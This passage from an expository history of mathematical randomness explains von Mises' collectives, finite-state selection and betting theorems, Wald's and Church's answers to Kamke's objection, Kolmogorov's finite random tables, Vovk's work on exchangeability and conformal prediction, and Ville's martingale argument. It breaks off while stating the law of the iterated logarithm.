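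*Automatic Kolmogorov complexity, normality and finite state dimension revisited* (2017) reaches the same result through data compression. Normal sequences are those that no finite machine can compress. When a finite machine selects which digits to bet on, it splits the sequence into two lists, the digits bet on and the digits passed over. We can rebuild the sequence from these lists by running the machine again, since its state shows which list the next digit comes from. So if the selected digits were compressible, the whole sequence would be too.

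Agafonov's theorem weakens von Mises' complaint about limited rules. Von Mises' favourite example, from 1940, was a match played in sets that end early. No fixed block of results shows where a new set begins, because in a long run of wins that depends on where the run started. But a machine with four states, one for each possible score within a set, can keep track of where each set begins. The theorem also holds for p other than ½, so Copeland's kind of randomness is enough to show that the player wins the same share of sets under either way of dividing the games.

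Some finite machines select a normal sequence from a normal sequence even when they break von Mises' ban on looking at a digit before deciding whether to keep it. Suppose we keep a digit whenever the number of 1s so far, including that digit, is even. The count is then even after each digit we keep. If the next digit is a 0, we keep it, and if it is a 1, we skip to the following 1 and keep that. The kept digits therefore contain 0s and 1s equally often. Carton and Vandehey (2019), in *Preservation of normality by non-oblivious group selection*, proved that a finite machine preserves normality if no digit sends two different states to the same state. Without that condition, a machine could keep only the 0s.

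### Varying the stakes

Agafonov's gambler only decides when to bet, but in 1972 the German mathematicians Claus Schnorr and Hermann Stimm also let him decide how much to stake. He bets at even money, and the machine's current state determines what fraction of his capital he stakes, so he can never go into debt. They proved that if the sequence is normal, his capital shrinks exponentially unless he eventually stops betting. If the sequence is not normal, some finite machine wins at an exponential rate.

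Suppose he stakes a fifth of his capital on ones at every digit. A one multiplies his capital by 1.2 and a zero by 0.8, so one of each leaves him with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what he had, and fifty of each leave him with 13%. For any fraction f, one of each multiplies his capital by (1 + f)(1 − f) = 1 − f², which is less than 1. With several states, the same calculation applies to each state separately, because by Agafonov's theorem the digits he bets on in that state are half ones and half zeros.

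If ones follow some block 60% of the time, a gambler who bets a fifth of his capital on a one after each occurrence of that block, at even odds, multiplies it by more than 500 million in a thousand bets. The Thue–Morse sequence, 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 …, is an extreme case. We build it by starting with 0 and repeatedly replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. Three equal digits never appear in a row, so a gambler who stakes everything on a change after each pair of equal digits wins every bet. Like Champernowne's sequence, it is half ones and follows a short rule, but a machine that remembers only the last two digits can beat it.

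Both theorems identify the same sequences, the normal ones, so a gambler with finite memory gains nothing by varying the stakes that he could not gain by choosing which digits to bet on. Ville's objection to von Mises relies on this equivalence failing for wider classes of rules.

In the first section, van Lambalgen's gambler tossed a second coin to decide when to bet. Bienvenu, Gimbert and Pulari proved in *The Agafonov and Schnorr-Stimm theorems for probabilistic automata* (2025) that a finite machine that tosses coins fails with probability one against a normal sequence, whether it selects digits or varies the stakes. In one proof, they write the result of the coin toss next to each digit and treat the pair as a single symbol, which turns the machine into an ordinary one. The result is not obvious, because coins can help a computer program with unlimited memory. On some sequences, no program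 without coins can win, but some program with coins wins with a probability as close to 1 as we like.

A gambler who fails with probability one can still have an average capital that grows without limit. Averages of this kind made the unlimited doubling system look profitable. *Characterizing normality via automata and random matrix products* (Bienvenu, Cifuentes and Gimbert, 2026) shows that this cannot happen to a coin-tossing finite machine betting against a normal sequence, because its average capital converges to a finite value.

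Real data are rarely exactly normal. Finite-state dimension measures how far a sequence falls short of normality. It is 1 minus the fastest rate, in doublings per digit, at which any finite machine can make a gambler's capital grow, and it equals 1 for normal sequences. If we put a zero before every digit of a normal sequence, a gambler who stakes everything on zero at the odd places doubles his money every two digits, so the dimension is ½. The new sequence is partly random, since selecting the odd places gives only zeros and selecting the even places recovers the original normal sequence.

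Bienvenu, Gimbert and Pulari (2025), in *A Markov-Chain Characterization of Finite-State Dimension and a Generalization of Agafonov's Theorem*, proved that such contrasts are limited when a sequence is nearly normal. Suppose a finite machine bets on a share λ of the digits in the long run. Then

λ × (dimension of the digits bet on) + (1 − λ) × (dimension of the rest)

is at least the dimension of the whole sequence, minus an error that becomes as small as we like for sequences close enough to normal. (The dimension of the rest is a slightly more generous version of the same measure.) So if no finite machine can win more than very slowly on the sequence as a whole, a gambler cannot use such a machine to pick out a regular share of its digits that is easy to predict. How close to normal the sequence must be depends on the machine.

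### Betting by the calendar

Other rules ignore the results and bet at places fixed in advance. Such a schedule can be written as a sequence, with 1 for "bet" and 0 for "skip". Teturo Kamae proved in 1973 that if the bets make up a positive share of all places in the long run, every normal sequence withstands the schedule if and only if the schedule has zero entropy. Takahashi (2011), in *Algorithmic analogies to Kamae-Weiss theorem on normal numbers*, also credits Benjamin Weiss, who had proved part of the result.

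Entropy measures how many different blocks of length n make up most of a sequence. For coin tosses the number is about 2ⁿ, so the entropy is one bit per toss. Zero entropy means the number grows more slowly than any exponential. Betting on every third toss is a schedule with zero entropy. So is the Fibonacci sequence 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 …, produced by repeatedly replacing 0 with 01 and 1 with 0. It never becomes periodic, so no finite machine can generate it by counting, but it has only n + 1 different blocks of length n.

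A schedule with zero entropy contains too little information to help a gambler. Each digit of a normal sequence has one bit of entropy, and knowing the schedule can reduce that by at most the schedule's own entropy, which is zero. Someone who knows the whole schedule, including its future, still has a full bit of uncertainty about each digit, so the digits at the chosen places are as evenly mixed as the rest.

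If the schedule has positive entropy, some normal sequence is correlated with it. In the simplest case, the schedule bets exactly where Champernowne's sequence has a one, so when used on that sequence it selects only ones. The same schedule gives no advantage against a real coin, so whether a schedule beats a sequence depends on both of them. The requirement that bets keep a positive share of the places also matters. The schedule 2, 10, 34, 98, … has zero entropy and wins every bet on Champernowne's sequence, but it becomes too sparse to meet that requirement.

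Manai describes a parallel theorem by Gérard Rauzy. Adding a fixed number to every normal number gives only normal numbers exactly when the fixed number's digits have zero entropy. Manai extended this to numbers that are normal in every base.

### One counter is enough

Merkle and Reimann (2006), in *Selection Functions that Do Not Preserve Normality*, showed that Agafonov's theorem fails if the finite machine is given a single unbounded counter. Such a machine can select a constant sequence from some normal sequence. They proved the same for rules based on linear grammars, which can recognise, for example, whether the digits so far form a palindrome.

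One sequence of the first kind records the tosses of a fair coin, except that whenever the numbers of heads and tails so far are equal, the next entry is heads. A gambler who uses a counter to track the lead of heads over tails can bet on heads at each tie and win every time. These ties keep recurring but become rarer, with about 800 in the first million digits. Forcing so few digits does not change the limiting frequency of any block, so with probability one the sequence is normal.

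This rule wins bets on the sequence but barely compresses it. Each sure win saves storing one digit, so 800 wins shorten a million digits by 0.08%, and this percentage tends to zero as the sequence grows. Carton and Perifel (2024) report that no finite machine with a single counter can compress a normal sequence. For finite machines, selecting digits, betting and compressing all define the same notion of randomness, but they no longer do when the machines have a counter.

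### Logarithm tables, and randomness relative to a class of rules

In 1919 von Mises remarked that the fifth digits in a table of logarithms look roughly like a collective, although anyone can compute them. The likeness is very rough. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the table, but for the numbers 1001 to 1010 the fifth digits are 3, 7, 0, 3, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9, 2. Each is 3 or 4 more than the one before, dropping any tens, so a player who has seen one digit can rule out eight of the ten possibilities for the next. From 4323 to 4363 the fifth digit is always 9. A machine with a modest memory could win by betting on much of this table without computing logarithms, but it could not win on Champernowne's sequence.

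Whether these digits are random depends on which betting rules a player may use. A player who knows only the overall frequencies cannot profit from the digits of the logarithm table, but one who remembers the last few digits can. No player with finite memory can beat Champernowne's sequence, though a short program can. A claim that no system works therefore always refers to a particular class of systems. A gambler who has tried a hundred systems on a sequence without success has learned something about those systems and others like them, but he cannot conclude that the digits are unpredictable. Similarly, claims that nobody can beat the stock market depend on the strategies and information an investor is allowed to use.

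Von Mises wanted an axiom without such a qualification. The widest class of rules anyone proposed for practical use was Alonzo Church's in 1940. It admits every computable rule, so neither Champernowne's sequence nor the logarithm table counts as random under it.

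## The rule that picks only winners: whether random sequences can exist

Von Mises' critics argued that no random sequences exist unless the rules a gambler may use are limited. The German mathematician Erich Kamke made the argument in a report to the German mathematical society in the early 1930s. Suppose a collective of zeros and ones has a limiting frequency of ones p strictly between 0 and 1. Every increasing list of whole numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, … or 2, 3, 5, 7, …, is a schedule of tosses to bet on, and all these lists exist before anyone tosses the coin. If the sequence begins 1 0 1 1 0, one of the lists begins 1, 3, 4 and goes on to name exactly the places where the sequence has a one. A gambler who bets on ones by that list wins every time. The frequency of ones among his bets is 1 instead of p, so the sequence is not a collective. The same reasoning applies to every other such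 sequence, so there are no collectives.

At a conference in Geneva in October 1937, the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet reviewed all the objections to collectives. According to *Roots of Randomness*, this sealed the defeat of von Mises' theory.

Von Mises' formula for selection rules does not exclude Kamke's list. Alonzo Church, in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940), showed this by giving every possible history of the game a number. He put a 1 in front of the results so far and read the digits as a binary number, so that the history 1 0 1 becomes 1101, or 13. A selection rule is then a function φ that gives 1 (bet) or 0 (skip) for each number. Before toss n the number always has n binary digits, so φ can take the value xₙ for every number with n digits. For a sequence that begins 1 0 1 1, the function looks like this:

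| Next toss | Numbers of the possible histories | Value of φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (bet) |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 0 (skip) |
| 3 | 4 to 7 | 1 (bet) |
| 4 | 8 to 15 | 1 (bet) |

The function φ takes only the toss number and the earlier results as input, as von Mises required, but its definition contains the winning places.

### What von Mises replied

Von Mises easily dismissed the argument. A list of the places where ones occur depends entirely on the outcomes, so the axiom never covered it. Kamke had repeated, almost word for word, von Mises' own 1919 proof that no formula can give a collective. Von Mises had concluded from it that nobody can have the list of winning places in advance, whereas Kamke concluded that collectives do not exist.

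Van Lambalgen traced the disagreement to different views of mathematics. Kamke, who had written a textbook on set theory, held that all infinite sequences and all lists of numbers already exist, so a rule for choosing bets can use the list of winning places just as it can use the list of primes. For von Mises, a function was something that someone had constructed. He compared collectives to the free choice sequences of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which a person makes up one term at a time and never finishes. Such a sequence has no completed list of winning places for a gambler to use.

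On van Lambalgen's reading, whether a list of numbers is admissible depends on the sequence it is applied to. A list of the tosses on which one coin landed heads is inadmissible for that coin, because it picks only heads, but it is admissible for choosing which tosses of a second coin to bet on, provided that nothing physical links the two coins.

This reply clears von Mises of contradiction, but it gives mathematicians no precise condition to check. Erhard Tornier, another German critic, thought that choosing without regard to the outcomes made sense in practice but could never have a purely mathematical definition. Church also thought this raised a serious question.

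In his later books von Mises stopped relying on a general notion of admissibility. The mathematical part of the theory now assumed only that the frequencies stay the same under a given set of rules, and only observation could show whether a real series of tosses behaves that way. Any one problem needs only a few rules. The proof of the product rule needs at most three, and the match played in sets of three games uses a handful. He kept admissibility as an informal explanation of why the frequencies don't change.

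This is considerably weaker than the 1919 axiom, which covered every choice that made no use of the outcomes. It also comes close to what von Mises criticised others for doing, which was to assume whatever randomness the problem at hand required. He could answer that he set no limit beforehand on the rules a problem might need. But then he had to show that a single sequence could satisfy a whole set of rules at once, and he had no proof.

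### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald, a young mathematician in Vienna, supplied the proof. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, describe how Popper explained his own version of collectives at the mathematician Karl Menger's seminar on 6 February 1935, and how Wald immediately responded with a proposal. Wald announced his theorem in 1936 and published the proof in 1937.

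A set of selection rules is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Wald proved that for any countable set of rules and any p strictly between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many sequences in which ones have limiting frequency p and no rule in the set changes that frequency.

A countable set of rules is large enough for any practical purpose, because stating a rule takes a finite text in some language, and we can list all such texts by length and then alphabetically. Kamke's schedules are too numerous for any such list. He also fixed the sequence first and then looked among all possible rules for one that beats it, whereas Wald fixed the rules first and then found a sequence that none of them beats.

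Two rules, "bet on even positions" and "bet after a 1", are enough to illustrate Wald's construction. Before each new term, we know whether each rule would bet on it, so the term belongs to one of four classes: neither rule bets, only the even-positions rule bets, only the after-a-1 rule bets, or both bet. We assign the terms in each class the values 0, 1, 0, 1, … in order, following the account in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2018).

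Term 1 has an odd position and no 1 before it, so neither rule bets, and the first entry in that class is 0. Term 2 has an even position and follows a 0, so it opens the class of the even-positions rule alone, again with 0. Term 3 belongs with term 1 and gets the second entry, a 1. Both rules bet on term 4, which opens their joint class with a 0. Continuing in this way gives

0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 …

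| Class | Terms | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule bets | 1, 3, 5, 9 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Only "even positions" bets | 2, 6, 8 | 0 1 0 |
| Only "after a 1" bets | 7, 11 | 0 1 |
| Both rules bet | 4, 10, 12 | 0 1 0 |

In each class, the zeros never outnumber the ones by more than one. Each rule bets on two of the classes, so among its bets the zeros never outnumber the ones by more than two. In the whole sequence they never outnumber the ones by more than four. The share of ones therefore tends to ½ both in the whole sequence and among the bets of each rule.

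The sequence is still easy to beat. From the fifth term on, it repeats the block 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 forever. Two zeros in a row are always followed by a 1, so a gambler who bets on 1 after two zeros never loses. Adding his rule to the list gives eight classes and a different sequence that none of the three rules beats, but a fourth rule will beat it.

For other frequencies we fill the classes with a different pattern, such as 0 0 1 0 0 1 … if p = ⅓. For an infinite list of rules, Wald added the rules one at a time, far enough apart that starting new classes doesn't affect the limiting frequency. Ville soon used a similar construction against the axiom.

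Wald also proved that anyone who can construct the list of rules can construct the collective too. This seems to conflict with von Mises' view that no formula can give a collective, and with his rejection of Copeland's sequences on the grounds that anyone can predict them. Yet von Mises welcomed Wald's theorem as a vindication in the proceedings of the Geneva conference. By 1940 he was arguing that although we don't know in advance which rules we will want to use, we can reasonably assume that they form a finite or countable set, so a collective for them exists. On that view, a gambler who beats one of Wald's sequences with a new rule has only shown that the rule was missing from the list.

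The usual modern proof is a few lines long and does not construct a sequence. Consider an infinite sequence of independent tosses of a coin that shows ones with probability p. By Doob's theorem on selecting independent trials and the law of large numbers, any given rule has probability zero of betting infinitely often and changing the limiting frequency of ones. A countable union of events of probability zero also has probability zero, so with probability one no rule on the list changes the frequency. Sequences of the required kind must therefore exist, and there are uncountably many of them, because a countable set of sequences would have probability zero.

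Kamke's argument depends on there being uncountably many schedules. Each one, fixed before the tosses, has probability zero of changing the frequency, but every sequence has a schedule that wins on it. Both can be true because uncountably many events of probability zero can together be certain.

### Church's choice of rules

Wald left open which countable set of selection rules to use, and a sequence that is random for one set may not be random for another. He suggested, as one possibility, admitting the rules definable in a fixed system of formal logic. Church objected that the choice of system would be arbitrary, and that the notion of definability leads to well-known paradoxes.

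Church's own proposal was to admit only the rules that are computable, or "effectively calculable" in the language of the time. A roulette player cannot use a function that merely exists, and even an exact definition is no help unless it tells him how to work out when to bet. Suppose we number all computer programs, and a rule tells the player to bet on toss n if program n eventually stops. The definition is exact, but Alan Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every n, whether program n stops. Church thought that scientists were in the same position as gamblers, since they cannot make predictions from a law unless they can calculate with it, at least approximately.

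The choice of programming language does not affect which rules are admissible or which sequences are random, because computability does not depend on the language. In the 1930s Church, Turing and others defined calculation in very different ways, and all their definitions turned out to cover the same functions.

Church-random sequences exist for every p. Each computable rule has a program, and programs are finite texts, so there are only countably many rules and Wald's theorem applies. For p = ½, Doob's theorem also shows that an endless series of fair tosses is Church-random with probability one.

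But no program can produce such a sequence if p is strictly between 0 and 1, because a gambler could run the program before each toss and bet only on the ones. This is von Mises' old argument about formulas, and it excludes not only Champernowne's sequence but also the binary digits of π and the output of any program that generates "random" numbers without input from outside. (Church stated the result without the restriction on p, but the sequence 1 1 1 1 … is computable and no rule changes its frequency.)

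The same reasoning shows that no program can list all the computable rules and nothing else. If one could, another program could apply Wald's construction to the list and produce a computable sequence that no computable rule beats, but no such sequence exists. Listing all programs is easy, but no general method can pick out the ones that always finish.

Church admitted that his definition made simple questions about coin tossing depend on "powerful (and dubious) non-constructive methods". He argued that any stricter definition would have the same drawback, and that any looser one would be open to von Mises' complaints about Copeland. He nevertheless recommended studying some looser ones, including one that allows only primitive recursive rules, which are roughly those whose programs contain no open-ended searches. A program can list these rules, so Wald's method can construct a sequence in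 which none of them changes the limiting frequency.

Church's class is too wide for a gambler, since it includes programs that would take longer than the age of the universe to decide on the tenth bet. But it is also narrow, because its rules, like those in von Mises' 1940 formula, do not use the toss of a second coin or the speed of the roulette ball.

### Tables of finite length

People can record only finite sequences, and Church's definition places no restriction on them. If we put a thousand zeros in front of a Church-random sequence, it is still Church-random. We can turn any computable rule for the new sequence into a computable rule for the old one by writing the thousand zeros into its program.

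For this reason, Kolmogorov thought that limiting frequencies could not justify using probability in practice. Vovk and Shafer (2003), in *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability*, report that he also doubted for many years whether anyone could state the frequency idea for a finite number of trials in purely mathematical terms. He never changed his mind about infinite sequences, but in 1962, while in India, he saw a way to treat finite ones. Very few rules are simple, so he could require a random finite table to pass all of them.

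Kolmogorov (1963), in *On Tables of Random Numbers*, defined randomness for a finite table relative to a set of betting rules. Muchnik and Semenov (2003), in *On the Role of the Law of Large Numbers*, gave a full proof of a theorem that he had only outlined. A table of L zeros and ones is like a row of face-down cards. A rule chooses a card and decides whether to bet on it before turning it over, and both choices may depend on all the cards turned over so far. Unlike von Mises' gambler, it may take the cards in any order. Given a set of rules, a minimum number of bets n and a tolerance ε, the table is random if, for every rule in the set that makes at least n bets on it, the share of ones among the cards it bets on differs from ½ by less than ε.

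Kolmogorov proved that such a table exists whenever n is at least 1/ε⁴ and the number of rules is less than

e^(2nε²(1 − ε)).

For a tolerance of 0.1, n must be at least 10,000. With n = 10,000 the exponent is 2 × 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 180, and e¹⁸⁰ is about 1.5 × 10⁷⁸. So for any set of fewer than 1.5 × 10⁷⁸ rules, there is a table in which the share of ones stays between 40% and 60% under every rule that makes at least 10,000 bets. The bound is the same whether the table has a million digits or a trillion.

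That is enough to include every rule that fits in a program of at most 32 eight-bit characters. If we count only rules that make at least 100,000 bets, the limit rises to 324 characters.

The proof is a finite version of the argument from probability zero. Suppose the table is filled by tossing a fair coin. For any one rule, the chance that it makes at least n bets and gets a share of ones outside the tolerance is less than e^(−2nε²(1 − ε)), which is e⁻¹⁸⁰ in the example. The chance that at least one rule does this is at most this bound times the number of rules. If the product is less than 1, there must be a table on which no rule does it.

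Kamke's objection also has a finite version. In a table of 20,000 digits, half of them ones, one schedule of 10,000 bets picks out exactly the ones. This does not conflict with the theorem, because there are about 10⁶⁰¹⁸ schedules of that size, far more than the theorem covers.

Kolmogorov also looked for the number of rules at which such tables cease to exist, but his two bounds were far apart. For a tolerance of 0.01 and at least 100 million bets, he showed that a table exists for any set of up to 2 to the power 28,565 rules. He also constructed a set of up to 2 to the power 4,200,000 rules for which no table exists. In a 1982 preface to a Russian edition of the article, he noted that the problem was apparently still open. Muchnik and Semenov solved it by showing that the smaller figure is nearly exact. For the same tolerance and number of bets, and a table of a trillion digits, fewer than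 2 to the power 29,146 rules are enough to rule out every table.

In the same preface Kolmogorov named the "strictly finite character" of his approach as its main difference from von Mises'. A real table can satisfy or fail his definition, but the definition sets no single standard of randomness, because whether a table passes depends on n, ε and the set of rules.

Kolmogorov never built a theory of probability on these tables. From 1965 he defined randomness by complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. There are about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 binary digits with exactly 500 ones, so 995 binary digits are enough to identify any one of them by its place in a list. He called such a sequence a Bernoulli sequence if, given its length and its number of ones, no description of it is much shorter than its place in the list. The alternating sequence 0 1 0 1 … is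 not a Bernoulli sequence, because a very short program produces it.

### Random order and independent trials

The mathematician Vladimir Vovk became Kolmogorov's student in Moscow in 1980. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recalls Kolmogorov telling him on a walk to a train station that we can only see finite sequences around us. Vovk finds Kolmogorov's 1963 tables awkward compared with his later definition of randomness by complexity. But in his first journal paper, Vovk argued that the later definition did not quite capture Kolmogorov's aim either, because it described sequences in random order, whereas Kolmogorov wanted to describe the results of independent trials with a fixed probability.

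Random order is technically called exchangeability, which means that every rearrangement of the same results is equally probable. Independent tosses of one coin are exchangeable, and so are the cards of a shuffled pack. For infinite sequences, assuming exchangeability is practically the same as assuming independent tosses of one coin. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a coin at random from a collection of differently biased coins and then tossed it forever. No statistical test can therefore reject one assumption without rejecting the other.

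For a fixed number of trials, the same result can have very different probabilities under exchangeability and under independence. Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, considers exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the tosses are independent, the probability of this is at most 2.52%, whatever the bias of the coin. If the sequence comes from shuffling 500 cards marked "heads" with 500 marked "tails", it is certain. The gap is wider when there are more possible outcomes. Seven independent draws from any single distribution produce each of the numbers 1 to 7 exactly once with a probability of at most 0.61%, whereas seven shuffled cards numbered 1 to 7 always do.

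Vovk's interest in the difference comes from conformal prediction, a method he helped develop for attaching reliable error rates to predictions. Suppose a courier has made nineteen deliveries, and we want a range for the time of the twentieth. We add each possible time to the list of nineteen known times and check which of the twenty is furthest from their average. If it is the time we added, we leave that time out of the range. When the twenty times are exchangeable and there are no ties, the true time is the furthest from the average with probability 1/20, so the range misses it 5% of the time.

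Conformal prediction does not use independence, and someone who assumes independence can sometimes make a much bolder prediction. After seeing six different numbers between 1 and 7, he can predict that the seventh will not be the missing one. If the draws are independent, the chance that seven draws produce all seven numbers is at most 0.61%. With seven observations, conformal prediction cannot rule out any value without accepting an error rate of at least 1/7. But the bolder prediction depends on independence, and it is always wrong when the numbers come from dealing seven shuffled cards numbered 1 to 7.

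Vovk builds on a result of Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman to show that such cases matter little. Any prediction method that is valid for independent trials can be turned into a conformal one that gives similar ranges, except on data atypical of independent trials. The original result used Kolmogorov complexity, which is defined only up to an unspecified constant. Kolmogorov guessed that the constant would be hundreds of bits, but even a constant of 100 can change a probability by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which makes the result useless to a statistician. Vovk restated it without such constants.

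If predictions continue indefinitely and the data remain exchangeable, the errors of conformal prediction are also independent of one another, like tosses of a biased coin. Someone who decides which predictions to trust by looking only at earlier errors will find the usual 5% of errors among the predictions he chose, even when the data themselves are quite predictable. Using other information may help. If the courier is often held up on Fridays, the range will miss more often on Fridays, and someone who knows the day of the week can avoid relying on it then.

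Exchangeability is a strong assumption about the world. Leibniz warned Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first law of large numbers, that causes do not stay constant and so neither do probabilities. Vovk writes that his opinion has changed over the years, and that he is still uncertain whether independent trials are a good starting point for studying less regular data or too limited for that purpose.

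## Ville's sequence, which passes the axiom and loses to a gambler

Wald's proposal of February 1935 answered the complaint that von Mises' axiom excludes every sequence. Jean Ville, a young French mathematician on a scholarship in Vienna, was attending Menger's seminar at the time and began to wonder whether the axiom excludes enough sequences. He announced his answer in 1936 and published the proof in his 1939 thesis.

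Ville proved that for any countable set of selection rules there is a sequence of zeros and ones in which ones have limiting frequency ½ and no rule in the set changes that frequency. Yet every initial stretch of this sequence contains at least as many zeros as ones, so the frequency of ones approaches ½ from below.

With a fair coin, the chance that the ones never outnumber the zeros is 6/16 over four tosses and about 1 in 1,253 over a million, and it tends to zero as the tosses continue. Ville (2009), in *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)*, recalled that he had looked for sequences whose frequencies converge too fast, guided by Joseph Liouville's proof that some numbers are not algebraic. Once he had his own proof, he saw that one-sided convergence was enough.

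### Why the zeros stay ahead

Wald's construction, which fills each class of terms with 0 1 0 1 …, produces such sequences automatically. Within a class, every one comes directly after a zero, so we can pair each one in the whole sequence with an earlier zero of its own. However far we read, the ones can at best draw level. With the rules "bet on even positions" and "bet after a 1", the construction gave 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 …, and the lead of the zeros over the ones runs

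1 2 1 2 3 2 3 4 3 2 1 2 …

Wald did not remark on this. Bienvenu and Shen find it strange that Ville, who cited Wald's paper many times, never mentioned how close it was to his own, more technical argument.

With k rules there are at most 2ᵏ classes, and each contributes at most one unpaired zero, so the zeros never lead by more than 2ᵏ. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, explain why an infinite list of rules needs more care. If we sorted terms by all the rules at once, every term might open a new class, and the sequence would be all zeros. Adding the rules one at a time can also fail. Rule 2 might bet once after rule 3 joins, once after rule 4 joins, and so on, each time in a new class, so that nearly all its bets fall on zeros.

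Their solution is to set a quota of bets for each level. Let rule 1 bet on every term. At level i, we sort a term by which of the first i rules bet on it. Each term starts at level 1 and moves from level i to level i + 1 only if every one of those rules that bets on it has already made more than 3ⁱ bets at level i. A rule has therefore made at least 3ⁱ bets by the time it reaches level i + 1, while the first i + 1 rules define at most 2ⁱ⁺¹ classes. Apart from a fixed number of early bets, the unpaired zeros make up at most 2 × (2/3)ⁱ of the rule's bets. This bound is 3.5% for i = 10 and 0.06% for i = 20, and it tends to 0, so the frequency of ones among the bets tends to ½.

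### Capital as a function of the results

Von Mises' gambler chooses when to bet. Ville let him choose the stake as well, on condition that he never bets more than he has. The odds are even, as for a fair coin. Write m(x) for the gambler's capital after the results x, and x0 and x1 for the same results followed by a zero or a one. If he has 5 units and stakes 2 on zero, he will have 7 or 3, and the average of these is 5. In general,

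m(x) = [m(x0) + m(x1)] / 2.

Ville called any function with this property a martingale, and only those that are never negative matter here. Each one determines a betting strategy, because the difference between m(x0) and m(x1) shows how much to stake and on which result.

The equation limits how often a gambler can get rich. Suppose he starts with 1 unit and stops betting as soon as he has C units. There are 2ᴺ equally probable histories of N tosses, and applying the equation N times shows that his average capital over all of them is still 1. If he reaches C in a share f of the histories, these alone contribute at least f × C to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So f × C ≤ 1, and

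probability of ever reaching C ≤ 1/C.

The bound, now known as Ville's inequality, holds for every N and therefore for an endless game. The probability that the gambler's capital grows without limit is below 1/C for every C, so it is zero.

A player with a bank of 1,023 units who bets one unit, doubles his stake after each loss and goes back to one unit after each win has a 37% chance of doubling his bank in a fair game before he loses it. By Ville's inequality, no system could give him more than 50%. He gets exactly 50% by staking the whole bank on one toss.

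Ville also proved a converse, that for any probability-zero set of sequences, some martingale grows without limit on every sequence in the set. Suppose a gambler has a reliable tip that the zeros will not fall behind during the first four tosses. The tip fits 6 of the 16 possible histories. If he bets so that his capital always equals the current chance of the tip coming true divided by 6/16, he will finish with 16/6 times his starting capital.

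| Results so far | Chance that the tip comes true | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6/16 | 1 |
| 0 | 6/8 | 2 |
| 0 0 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 0 1 | 1/2 | 1.33 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

The gambler stakes everything on zero at the first toss. After 0 0 he can stop, because the ones can no longer overtake the zeros. After 0 1 he again stakes everything on zero. A tip that the ones never overtake the zeros in the first million tosses would multiply his money by 1,253. If he has an endless series of ever less probable tips, he can set aside part of his capital for each one, and his winnings have no limit.

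A gambler can combine a hundred strategies, or infinitely many, into one martingale by dividing his capital among them, and he wins without limit if any one of them does. So where Wald needed a countable set of selection rules, Ville needed only one martingale. For a fair coin, he found a martingale that wins without limit whenever a sequence violates von Mises' first axiom, that is, whenever the frequency of ones does not converge to ½. After r ones in n tosses, the gambler bets a fraction (r + 1)/(n + 2) of his capital on one and the rest on zero. If 600 of the first 1,000 tosses are ones, he has multiplied his capital by more than 21 million. The law of large numbers then follows from Ville's inequality.

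Kamke's objection still applies. For every sequence there is a martingale that bets everything on the correct next term each time, so no sequence can prevent every martingale from winning. Ville, like Wald, therefore had to restrict himself to a countable set of martingales, and he suggested those that somebody could state.

### How to beat the sequence

A gambler who knows only that the zeros will never fall behind the ones can become as rich as he likes. The zeros' lead either grows without limit or keeps returning to some lowest value d, and Bienvenu and Shen give a strategy for each case.

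If the lead of zeros over ones grows without limit, the gambler starts with one unit and bets one unit on zero at every toss. His capital is always 1 plus the lead, so he never goes into debt and his capital also grows without limit.

If the lead keeps returning to a lowest value d, then from some point on it never drops below d. After that, whenever the lead is d, the next term must be a zero, because a one would take the lead to d − 1, so the gambler bets on zero. In the sequence that Wald's method gave for two rules, the lead returns to 1 every eight terms. A gambler who stakes everything on zero whenever the lead is 1 wins at terms 2, 4, 12, 20 and so on, and after 100 terms he has 16,384 times his original capital.

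He doesn't know in advance which case he is in or what d is, so he splits his capital. He puts half into a fund that stakes its starting amount on zero at every toss, a quarter into a fund for d = 0, an eighth into one for d = 1, a sixteenth into one for d = 2, and so on. Each of the funds for a particular d stakes half its current value on zero whenever the lead equals its number. The fund for the true d may lose some bets before the lead has dropped below d for the last time, but only finitely many. After that it wins every bet, and each win multiplies its value by 1.5. The wrong funds can lose no more than he put into them.

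For a sequence that passes all of Church's rules, he needs only the first fund. "Bet whenever the lead is exactly d" is a computable selection rule. If the lead kept returning to a lowest value d, this rule would eventually select only zeros. So in a Church-random sequence where the zeros never fall behind, their lead must grow without limit.

The gambler wins although his long-run edge is zero. Suppose zeros lead by 1,000 after a million tosses. The frequency of ones is then 49.95%, and a player who has staked one unit on zero each time is 1,000 units ahead, an average gain of 0.1% of his stakes. The axiom of randomness restricts only this average gain, so his lead can keep growing while the average shrinks to zero.

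Ville was interested in how little a gambler needs to know. He had been struck by Laplace's remark about a coin that is slightly biased in an unknown direction. If the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.45, the probability of two heads in a row is 0.2525 instead of 0.25. A gambler can stake a dollar on heads and, if he wins, stake two dollars on heads again. He gains three dollars with probability 0.2525 and otherwise loses one, for an average gain of one cent. Similarly, Ville's gambler may know only that the frequency will approach ½ from one side, without knowing which side or from what point on. He uses further funds to cover the different possibilities.

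### The law of the iterated logarithm

With a fair coin, zeros and ones keep exchanging the lead forever, and the law of the iterated logarithm describes how far each side gets ahead. Let dₙ be the number of zeros minus the number of ones after n tosses. With probability one, dₙ comes within any chosen percentage of

√(2n × ln ln n)

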